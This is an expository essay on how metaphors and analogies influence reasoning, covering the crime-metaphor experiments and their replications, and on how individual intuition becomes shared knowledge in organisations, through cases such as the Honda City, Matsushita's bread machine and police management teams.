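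Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a similar difference in later experiments in the series, which changed a single word so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. The difference disappeared when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so merely thinking about the word was not enough. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the report's last sentence. They concluded that an early metaphor affects how readers interpret what comes next, such as a sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems".

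In the first experiment, only 3 per cent of participants named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most chose the statistics. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found that people who couldn't remember the metaphorical word were affected as much as those who could. A manager therefore can't find out whether a metaphor has swayed her team by asking them, just as Nisbett and Wilson couldn't learn from shoppers that the position of the stockings mattered.

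### The option that changed sides

Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version of the report that called crime just "a problem", and another that left out later phrases that might support the metaphor. People ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement. None of the experiments found any effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. In that experiment, the average number of enforcement policies in the top two was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

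In the two experiments that also surveyed people beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading the report, whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime has this effect. But the question before the report was about the country's ten largest cities, while the one after it was about a city where crime was rising fast, which might be a good reason to want more police.

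Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that one of the five policies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, had changed its meaning. In their earlier ratings, people had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but by 2014 a new group placed it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, combined part of the data from Steen's fourth experiment with a new experiment of their own, and found a small effect in the direction they had predicted.

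| Share who preferred enforcement | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word | 71% | 54% |
| Synonym task, no metaphor in the report | 64% | 65% |
| One word, choosing what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| The same, with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, fourth experiment: first choice | 53% | 55% |
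| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: combined data, watch counted as reform | 34% | 30% |
| New experiment with only two policies | 61% | 53% |

The reply is reasonable but not decisive. The new ratings came from separate people, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not simply reclassify the option to suit their theory. The combined data also show that the metaphor made some difference to which policy people chose, however anyone classifies the policies. But nearly all of that difference came from the neighbourhood watch option, which 32 per cent of people chose after reading that crime was a virus and 20 per cent after reading that it was a beast. Under the old classification, the same data would show that calling crime a virus makes people want more enforcement. The theory looks less secure because the direction of its main result depends on how people rate one ambiguous option.

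The last experiment in the table avoids this problem because people could choose only between more street patrols and better education. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that significantly more than half of the choices matched the metaphor, with an effect size of 0.09. But patrols were more popular in both groups, so it is better to compare the groups directly (61 against 53 per cent). A difference this large would turn up by chance about 8 times in 100, above the usual cut-off of 5.

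They also doubt that "problem" is a neutral word. People rated it as making crime sound much less severe (58 out of 100) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78) did. This is a fair objection to using "problem" as a baseline, but it doesn't explain why "beast" and "virus" gave such similar results in Steen's experiments.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find that metaphors persuade people slightly more than literal wording does, on average. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) covers experiments on politics, and earlier reviews cover persuasion more generally. The results vary a lot between studies, and some metaphors have no effect or backfire. Most of these experiments compare a metaphor with literal language, so they don't directly test whether two metaphors lead to different conclusions.

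A single word in a stranger's report is a weak test of how metaphors can affect people at work, where colleagues may use the same one for years. The criminologist George Kelling described a case in which police spent 15 months trying to catch a man who raped 11 girls. They kept information from the public so that they could set traps for him, although sharing it might have prevented some of the attacks. Kelling blamed the idea that police work is a hunt, and wrote that the girls were victims "not only of a rapist, but of a metaphor". But police might keep such information secret for other reasons, and we can't know whether they would have acted differently without the metaphor. Cases like this suggest how much harm a metaphor could do, but don't show how often it happens.

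### Medical students and the rowing crew

Misleading comparisons are easier to identify in medicine, because teachers know the right answer. In 1989 the educational psychologist Rand Spiro and his colleagues described how medical students go wrong when they learn a complicated idea through one good analogy. The analogy helps at first, but students later tend to reduce the whole idea to the part the analogy covers, and they may keep doing so even after they have learned facts that don't fit.

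Students who think of blood vessels as pipes easily understand that a narrow vessel resists the flow of blood. But arteries also stretch with every heartbeat, which affects how hard the heart has to work. Students overlook the stretching because household pipes are rigid. Their mistake is an omission rather than a false belief taken from plumbing that they could simply correct.

Spiro's group recommended using several analogies, each chosen to correct what another gets wrong. A muscle fibre contracts because many tiny projections on one set of filaments pull on another set. A rowing crew illustrates many small units pulling together, but wrongly suggests that the projections move in unison. A turnbuckle, a metal sleeve that draws two rods together when turned, shows that the filaments slide towards the middle from both ends without getting shorter, but it has nothing like the oars' separate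 pulls. A woven finger trap shows that the fibre gets thinner as it stretches, which the other two analogies don't. Students learn which analogy to use for which question.

Spiro's proposal to teach a concept with several analogies is much like using water to think about batteries and a crowd to think about resistors. It takes more work than using one analogy, since students have to understand every source and remember where each one fails. The proposal came mainly from studying students' errors. Teachers could test it by giving one class a single analogy and another class several, spending the same time on both, and then asking about the points that the single analogy leaves out.

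### Testing a metaphor before acting on it

The recruit can check the officer's metaphor by listing what he knows about someone holding their breath and asking whether each point is also true of the fire.

| Someone holding their breath | The fire in the closed house |
|---|---|
| Is quiet but still needs air | The same |
| Will gasp at the first chance | The same: air rushes in when a door opens |
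| Can't keep it up for more than a few minutes | Different: the house can stay dangerous for much longer |
| Is safe again after taking a breath | Different: fresh air is what causes the explosion |

The last row matters most because there the metaphor could get someone killed. People want to give air to someone struggling for breath, so a recruit who took the comparison too far might open a window to help. As with the cut water pipe, he can't see the mistake from the comparison alone, so he should ask the officer where her metaphor would mislead him.

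It is harder to notice what a metaphor hides, because people rarely miss what they aren't thinking about. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Thibodeau and Boroditsky quote, complained about politicians who wanted to "jump-start" the American economy. A stalled car needs one quick push, so the phrase made short-term measures seem sufficient when he thought the economy needed years of support. In 2015 David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit habits that raise their risk, perhaps because cutting down on something doesn't feel much like fighting.

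A second metaphor can show what the first leaves out. If the officer had compared the house to a pressure cooker, the recruit would have thought about the hot gases inside, which the breath-holding metaphor omits, and would not have wanted to open the door. But he might have concluded that opening it slowly was safe, since a pressure cooker is harmless once the steam has escaped. The breath-holding metaphor corrects that mistake because it implies that the fire is short of air, which even a slowly opened door would let in.

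## How one person's intuition becomes a group's shared understanding

Once the fire officer has told the recruit that the fire is holding its breath, both of them know why the door should stay shut, but the other crews in the city don't. For the remark to spread to those crews, it has to still make sense when others repeat it, and it has to fit what crews actually do at a fire. It may eventually appear in a training manual, after people have forgotten who said it first.

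Crossan, Lane and White (1999), in *An Organization Learning Framework*, divide this path into four processes. Intuiting is recognising a pattern or possibility in one's own experience before consciously thinking about it. Interpreting is explaining the insight to oneself and to others, through words or actions. Integrating is developing a shared understanding in a group and acting on it together. Institutionalizing is building what the group has learned into rules and systems, so that people keep acting on it after the original members have left. The three management scholars list what goes into each process and what comes out:

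| Level | Process | Inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Intuiting | Experiences, images, metaphors |
| Individual and group | Interpreting | Language, cognitive map, conversation and dialogue |
| Group and organisation | Integrating | Shared understandings, mutual adjustment, interactive systems |
| Organisation | Institutionalizing | Routines, diagnostic systems, rules and procedures |

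An organisation uses interactive systems, such as a regular strategy meeting, to consider how the future might differ from the past. It uses diagnostic systems to keep its daily routine on course.

The neonatal nurses who could sense infections went through something like all four processes. They recognised sick babies, outside researchers interviewed them and helped them find words for the signs, nurses at another hospital confirmed the signs, and a training programme passed them on. The nurses needed the researchers' help to get past the first process, which suggests that an intuition can easily stay with the person who has it.

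Learning also flows back from the organisation to its members. A list of early signs helps a new nurse notice them, but it may also lead her to ignore a sign that isn't on the list. Crossan, Lane and White think every organisation has to balance using what it has already learned against learning something new. Rules tend to fall behind practice. Crossan, Lane and White mention order clerks who improvised a better procedure, though their finished work looked as if they had followed the official one.

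### The first words

In Crossan, Lane and White's framework, expert intuition is the recognition of past patterns, which they compare to "unconscious recollection". A chess master once had to work out plans that now seem obvious, but no longer consciously remembers the reasons for them. They consider this kind of intuition very difficult to bring to the surface, examine and explain because it depends on one person's experiences. Forgetting can only be part of the explanation, because experts may never have been conscious of some of the cues they use.

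Entrepreneurial intuition, the sense that something new might be possible, is also hard to share, because the new thing doesn't exist yet and has no name. It is hard to distinguish from luck as well. Fred Smith saw the potential of reliable overnight parcel delivery and founded Federal Express, but his electronic mail service, Zapmail, failed. Howard Head succeeded twice, with a metal ski and an oversized tennis racket. Crossan, Lane and White admit that nobody can judge such an insight right or wrong in advance. To find out whether entrepreneurs' intuitions do better than chance, someone would have to count the forgotten products whose inventors felt just as sure.

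People often use metaphor when they first put either kind of intuition into words. Crossan, Lane and White borrow the example of a four-year-old whose foot has gone to sleep. He doesn't have a word for the feeling, so he tells his mother that it feels like stars are hitting his foot. She can recognise what he means and teach him the word "numb". Inventors also lack a word for what they sense, but nobody can teach it to them because nobody else has one either.

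Crossan, Lane and White's main business example is Steve Jobs, who described the personal computer as an appliance. The word suggested something small, affordable and easy to use, and more literal terms such as "graphical user interface" came later. They argue that Apple would have become a very different company if he had called it a business assistant. This is plausible but impossible to check, and Jobs may have chosen the metaphor because he already wanted that kind of machine. They say in a footnote that they use the Apple story as an illustration, not as evidence.

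### Which ideas get through

The framework describes how one person's intuition can become a group's shared understanding, but does not predict which intuitions will. The journal's reviewers noticed this before publication and made the three scholars remove the word "theory" from their title. An editor explained that a framework gives a set of concepts, while a theory explains how, why and when they are related.

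Twelve years later, in *Reflections on the 2009 AMR Decade Award*, Crossan, Maurer and White examined 314 of the works that cited the article, which had become the journal's most cited of its decade. About 55 per cent cited it only once, either to set up an argument or in passing, and only a small portion made explicit use of the four processes. Many treated the framework as if it were already a theory. Crossan and colleagues concluded that no accepted theory of organisational learning had emerged, and suspected that having a convenient framework may have discouraged people from building one. They did find one empirical test that gave the framework some support. Organisations that used learning practices at one level were more likely to use them at another, though this might be because well-run companies do more of everything.

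The most obvious thing missing from the 1999 article is power. In *The Politics of Organizational Learning*, Lawrence, Mauws and colleagues point out that we might expect the best ideas to get through, but organisations are full of people with interests of their own. They match each process with the form of power they think helps it most:

- Interpreting depends on influence, such as persuasion, negotiation and flattery. Several people may be competing to have their own reading of events accepted, and those with expertise, scarce resources or social skill have an advantage.
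- Integrating depends on force, meaning the ability to restrict what others can do. A manager may set the agenda, limit the alternatives or remove an opponent.
- Institutionalizing depends on domination, which restricts people's choices without anyone having to step in each time. A computer system that won't accept an order without a certain code is an example.
- Intuiting depends on discipline, which includes training and socialisation. These determine what experience people get, and so which patterns they can learn to recognise.

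If a junior nurse and a consultant have opposite feelings about a baby, the consultant's feeling is much more likely to become the ward's view, whichever of them is right. Lawrence and colleagues propose these links but did not test them. Crossan and colleagues accept that any theory of organisational learning should account for power, and note that the words "power", "politics" and "emotion" never appear in the original article.

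### From metaphor to analogy to model

In *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, Nonaka (1994) says more about how an intuition turns into something a company can make. He argues that new knowledge starts with individuals and that the organisation's job is to amplify it. He divides tacit knowledge into technical skills and "mental models", which include beliefs and viewpoints. He thinks knowledge grows by moving back and forth between tacit and explicit forms. People share tacit knowledge by working together (socialization), put it into words (externalization), combine it with other explicit knowledge (combination), and absorb the result through practice (internalization).

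Metaphor is part of externalization. In their 1995 book *The Knowledge-Creating Company*, Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe three steps. First, people use a metaphor to join two distant ideas in one image, which gives them a direction before they can say exactly what they mean. Then they use an analogy to work out how the two ideas are alike and how they differ. Finally, they express the resulting idea in a model consistent enough for others to build from.

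Their most detailed example of externalization is the Honda City. In 1978 Honda asked a young team, with an average age of 27, to develop a new kind of car. After some false starts, the team leader, Hiroo Watanabe, came up with the slogan "Theory of Automobile Evolution", which led the team to ask what a car would eventually become if it were a living thing. They answered that it should give as much room as possible to people and as little as possible to machinery, which they shortened to "man-maximum, machine-minimum". They thought of a sphere, which encloses the most volume for its surface area. A car closer to a sphere would have to be short and tall, so they called the idea "Tall Boy". The City went on sale in 1981, when most people expected cars to be long and low.

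The evolution metaphor contributed less to the design than the sequence of events suggests. Evolution doesn't imply that later forms have more room inside. Species adapt to their surroundings, and many have become longer and lower. In structure-mapping terms, the team carried over little more than the idea that cars change over time and their present shape needn't be final. That may have been what they needed to question a shape everyone took for granted, but their preference for passengers over machinery must have come from somewhere else. The sphere was more useful for design because it connected the goal to a definite shape.

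A case from Canon shows the analogy step more clearly. A team designing a small copier wanted a drum cheap enough to throw away, because the drum caused most of the maintenance. The team leader sent out for beer and asked what it cost to make the aluminium can. A drum needs far more precision than a can, so the engineers had to work out how the two differed as well as how they were alike. They found a way to make drums cheaply from aluminium.

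In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay doubts that cases like the Honda City show tacit knowledge becoming explicit. The designers would need to have held the idea tacitly before they expressed it, but nobody checked whether they had, and they may have thought of it during the project. He suggests mapping people's ideas before and after such discussions. People also use metaphors constantly, so if a metaphor were enough to show that tacit knowledge was becoming explicit, this would be happening whenever anyone spoke. The car and copier examples also both come from successful projects, and we don't hear about the slogans of teams whose products failed.

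### The baker and the bread machine

Nonaka and Takeuchi's most famous case involves a skill, which makes the tacit knowledge easier to see. In the 1980s, the Japanese company Matsushita was developing the first fully automatic home bread maker, but an early prototype made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, suggested learning from the head baker at the Osaka International Hotel, who was known for making the best bread in the city.

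She trained with him by watching, copying and practising. Her loaves kept coming out different from his even though they used the same ingredients, and at first neither of them could say why. Eventually she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and told them to make the machine's propeller move faster or more strongly. They added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned, so that it would stretch. After a year of trial and error they were satisfied with the machine's bread, and the machine went on sale in 1987.

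Nonaka and Takeuchi conclude that Tanaka turned the baker's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, which the company then built into a product. But part of their account, which Tsoukas (2002) quotes in full in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, makes the phrase "twisting stretch" look less powerful. Others at Matsushita were puzzled by what Tanaka had learned, so engineers also went to the hotel to knead and bake. The division chief said that if craftsmen couldn't explain their skills, engineers should become craftsmen. So the phrase seems to have worked mainly among people who had felt the dough themselves. It is also hardly a metaphor, since the baker did twist and stretch the dough.

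Writers about crafts have long relied on this kind of shared experience. *Bread as Mediating Material* (Le Pouesard, 2020) describes a manuscript that tells readers to knead stucco "as if you wanted to make bread". The instruction is short because readers already know how dough feels. The engineers at Matsushita had the opposite problem because bread was what they didn't understand.

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim that the machine contained the baker's knowledge by making bread with and without a bread maker and comparing the work involved. They found that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the actions involved in making bread. Otherwise it relies on people, who still have to get suitable ingredients and notice when a loaf has gone wrong, for example. The master baker didn't need this help. They call the machine a "social prosthesis":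 like an artificial leg, it doesn't reproduce what it replaces, but it can work well because its users adapt to it. They argue that the engineers had fitted a device into a rearranged kitchen rather than made the baker's tacit knowledge explicit.

Gourlay reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side. Bakeries in 1940s Britain already kneaded large amounts of dough by machine, so kneading was never a purely human art. He argues that the designers replaced the baker's task with a new one that a machine could do, much as people learned to fly only after they stopped imitating birds. He also questions whether the twist explained the bread's taste, which he attributes to the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking. The team changed many other things during development, and people often credit the wrong cause for a success. He allows that copying the twist may have mattered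 if the kneading itself was the problem.

Tsoukas makes the more radical claim that nobody can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. He draws on Polanyi's point that the details of a skill lose their meaning when a person focuses on them. A baker who attends to his fingers no longer finds there what he was relying on, whereas a reader can go back over each step of a mathematical proof and lose nothing. Tsoukas objects that Nonaka and Takeuchi treat tacit knowledge as a set of rules the baker follows but hasn't yet stated, which Tanaka only had to find and write down. On this view, Tanaka learned much more at the hotel than she told the engineers, and "twisting stretch" was something new that she made from her own experience rather than a piece of the baker's.

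Tsoukas still thinks people should talk about their skills. They can point out features that others have missed and draw new distinctions, and he believes new knowledge comes from such conversations. So he would accept Tanaka's phrase but reject the idea that it contained what the baker knew.

Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) defend the theory in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion* by treating tacit and explicit knowledge as two ends of a continuum. This helps with knowledge that is merely unsaid, which one good question can bring out. It doesn't answer Tsoukas's objection that no amount of description can make a skill such as kneading fully explicit. The critics have the better case on the bread machine, because a team can get a useful product, and even a useful phrase, out of an expert's skill without having captured the skill. A company that thinks it has captured the skill might wrongly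 conclude that it no longer needs the baker.

### A paintbrush as a pump

In the essay *Generative metaphor* (1993, first published in 1979), the philosopher Donald Schön described a group that found its metaphor while looking at the problem together. Researchers were trying to improve a synthetic-bristle paintbrush that applied paint unevenly. They compared it with a natural brush and noticed that natural bristles have split ends. They split the ends of the synthetic bristles, but this didn't help much.

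Then someone said that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. When a painter presses a brush against a wall, he forces paint out through the spaces between the bristles. The researchers had been looking at the bristles themselves, but now began to study the spaces between them. They noticed that natural bristles bent in a gentle curve, while the synthetic ones bent at a sharp angle that they thought might choke the flow. They tried ways of making the synthetic bristles curve more gradually, and some of these gave a smoother coat.

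Schön calls a metaphor generative if it leads people to see something new in this way. He insists that the researchers saw the brush as a pump before they could say how the two were alike, and worked out the shared features afterwards. This is compatible with structure mapping, which starts only once people have both things in mind. Schön's account also suggests that a group shouldn't demand a full justification as soon as someone offers a comparison.

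The group quickly accepted the pump metaphor because everyone could test it by pressing a brush against a surface and watching, without having to trust the person who thought of it. Schön was more worried about social policy, where people use such metaphors without realising it and can't test them so easily. A whole group can then share a metaphor and still be wrong about what to do. Planners who see a slum as blighted will think it obvious that they should clear it, while those who see it as a community that has grown up naturally will want to protect it. Each side can find facts that support its view, and by the time anyone knows which was right, the houses may be gone.

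### How pairs settle on a name

These stories each describe a single case, and most were told after a success. Controlled evidence of how people come to share a description comes from a much simpler task. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had eight pairs of students talk about 12 abstract figures made from geometric pieces. The students in each pair couldn't see each other. One, the director, had the figures in a particular order, and the other, the matcher, had to put an identical set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

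At first the directors used about 41 words for each of the 12 figures. By the sixth round they used about eight. One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". Directors could describe a figure literally, by its triangles and angles, but many descriptions compared the whole figure to a person or object, and these were easy to shorten.

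The pairs settled on these names together. A director would offer a description, often hesitantly, and the matcher would accept it, ask a question or suggest something better. They went on only when both seemed satisfied that they meant the same figure. In an earlier experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, speakers who got no response from a listener shortened their descriptions much less. So descriptions get shorter partly through repetition and partly because speakers hear that they have been understood.

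Outsiders understand such names less well. Michael Schober and Clark tested this in 1989 by having other people listen to the whole conversation and arrange the figures too. The listeners heard every word the matcher heard but made more mistakes. They couldn't ask the director what he meant, and he moved on when the matcher was ready, even if they weren't. Someone who hears only "the ice skater" is even worse off, since several of the figures could pass for one. Directors usually go back to longer descriptions when they get a new partner who wasn't there.

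The figures were much easier to share than an expert's intuition, because both students had all 12 in front of them and there was a right answer. A nurse and her colleague may look at the same baby and see different things, and neither can be sure who is right. But the experiments suggest why an expression that works well on one ward can mean nothing on the next. If a hospital puts "doll baby" in its handbook because experienced nurses find it useful, it will pass on the short name without the longer explanations that first made it clear. New staff would probably need to see a few such babies and ask questions about them, just as the nurses who coined the name did.

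### When a whole team has the same feeling

Several experts may also arrive at the same intuition before anyone explains it. In *Collective Intuition*, Akinci and Sadler-Smith (2018) looked for this in the senior management teams of three British police organisations. They define collective intuition as judgements that people form independently, from their own expertise, and then share and interpret together. They interviewed 23 people, mostly in groups, and asked each team to describe one decision in which its intuition had succeeded and one in which it had failed.

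In one of the successes, an officer felt that a planned event shouldn't go ahead. He took it to an assistant chief constable, who brought in the finance director, and the three quickly agreed to cancel the event. In one of the failures, officers searched a house for drugs based on intelligence that was later found to be inadequate and inaccurate. One of them had gone to look at the address several times and had become convinced, partly because the curtains were drawn, that it "looks like a drugs address".

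Akinci and Sadler-Smith report that teams combined intuition with deliberation in all three successes, while deliberation was missing from the failures. They therefore add a process called "inquiring" to Crossan, Lane and White's framework, alongside intuiting. Checking an intuition is sensible, but their own account makes the difference between successes and failures less clear. The intelligence unit had gathered and compared information before the drugs search, and the officer's visits were meant as a check, though he seems to have used them to confirm what he already believed. The study also covers only six decisions, and the teams chose them after they knew the outcomes, when it's easy to remember a success as better considered than it was.

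It is also doubtful that the judgements were independent. The assistant chief constable recalled that his colleague had already made up his mind about the event and had come to him to "confirm, endorse, rubber-stamp that decision". Agreement among three people is much weaker evidence when two of them heard the first one's view before forming their own. Interviewing people in groups may have added to the problem, because a team recounting events together is likely to present itself as having agreed.

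In another failure, one force planned an event whose programme offered people a "colour profile". A member of the senior team argued for it and won the others over, and there was an outcry in the media. Afterwards a colleague called Karen said she had still felt it was wrong and should have been more forceful. Her intuition could have saved the team from embarrassment, but she gave way. Lawrence and colleagues found that the original framework left out this kind of politics. A team could reduce the risk by having everyone write down their first reaction before anyone speaks, much as people do in a premortem.

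A senior officer said that virtually everyone in the unit knew about the failed drugs search, and that it had become common sense to make sure the information behind a warrant was current. The search didn't lead to a new procedure. Akinci and Sadler-Smith call this kind of learning internalising, and distinguish it from institutionalising because the lesson exists only in what people remember and do. It takes less work than writing a rule for every mistake, but the lesson is lost when those people leave, unless they tell the story to their replacements.

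### Apprenticeship

Besides using metaphor, people can pass on an intuition through apprenticeship, which has the great advantage that the expert doesn't have to explain anything. Tanaka went to the hotel because nobody could tell her what she needed to know. Polanyi thought that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up the rules of the art, including some the master doesn't know he follows.

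An apprentice has to trust the master before she can tell whether he deserves it. Polanyi acknowledged this, and thought only a person who surrenders uncritically to imitation could learn these hidden rules. But an apprentice who does so will pick up the master's mistakes along with his skill. A student of the New York physician who felt his patients' tongues would have learned to feel tongues, and would have seen typhoid follow just as his teacher predicted.

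Apprenticeship is also slow, and one baker can teach only a limited number of people at once. An expert can share a metaphor with a whole fire service in an afternoon, though each listener learns far less from it. The two work well together, because the apprentice learns from the expert's remark where to look, and then sees in the work what the remark means. Gourlay points out that people regularly learn skills without personal contact with an expert, so much of the benefit of apprenticeship may come from practice. He suggests that the expert often helps by limiting what beginners can try, so that they practise the right things.

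### Passing on the examples

An expert can also share the cases her intuition came from. Suppose an experienced lender distrusts a loan application but can't say why. If she tries to justify her distrust, she will probably find a respectable reason, such as optimistic sales figures, that has little to do with her feeling. If she says the business plan reads like a holiday brochure, her colleagues will have some idea what bothers her. She could also show them ten old applications that gave her the same feeling and ten that didn't, along with what happened to each loan.

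This fits what we know about how experts learn. If their patterns come from experience with many cases, other people can form similar patterns from the same cases without anyone naming the features. That is why an album of the rare types would have helped chick sexers. Examples also leave colleagues free to disagree. Someone may read the 20 applications and notice that the lender's bad feeling goes with clumsy writing, and that the clumsy writers repaid their loans as often as anyone else. Colleagues could not have seen this from an argument or a metaphor, because both present only the expert's interpretation of her experience.

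People at work already share examples as stories. The anthropologist Julian Orr watched photocopier technicians in the 1980s and found that they relied heavily on stories about difficult machines. They told these stories while repairing a machine, to figure out what might be wrong, and over lunch, so the others could recognise one technician's strange case if they met it themselves. Crossan, Lane and White consider storytelling a large part of how groups learn, because stories keep the complications of real work that manuals leave out.

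But people telling a story choose details based on what they think mattered. People also prefer to tell stories that are dramatic and end well. A nurse who describes only the babies she was right about will teach her colleague to worry too often, because the colleague never hears about the babies who looked the same and were fine. She should include her false alarms and the cases she missed, as Militello's interviewers made sure to do.

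Experts may struggle to find their examples. Most of Klein's fire officers no longer remembered individual house fires clearly, so they couldn't have shared the ones they had learned from. Examples are easier to find in organisations that keep records, as long as the records contain what the expert responded to. This is true of a lender's files, which contain every word she read, but not of a patient's chart, which doesn't show how a baby lay in his cot.

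Nobody can pass on 20 years of cases either, but a colleague may not need to see that many. The negotiation students learned more from two cases when they compared them than when they read them separately. So the lender might start by showing her colleagues two applications that look different but worried her in the same way, and ask what they have in common. If they can't see it, she can try the holiday brochure. She can then give them a third application and see whether they now share her doubts before she tells them what she thinks.
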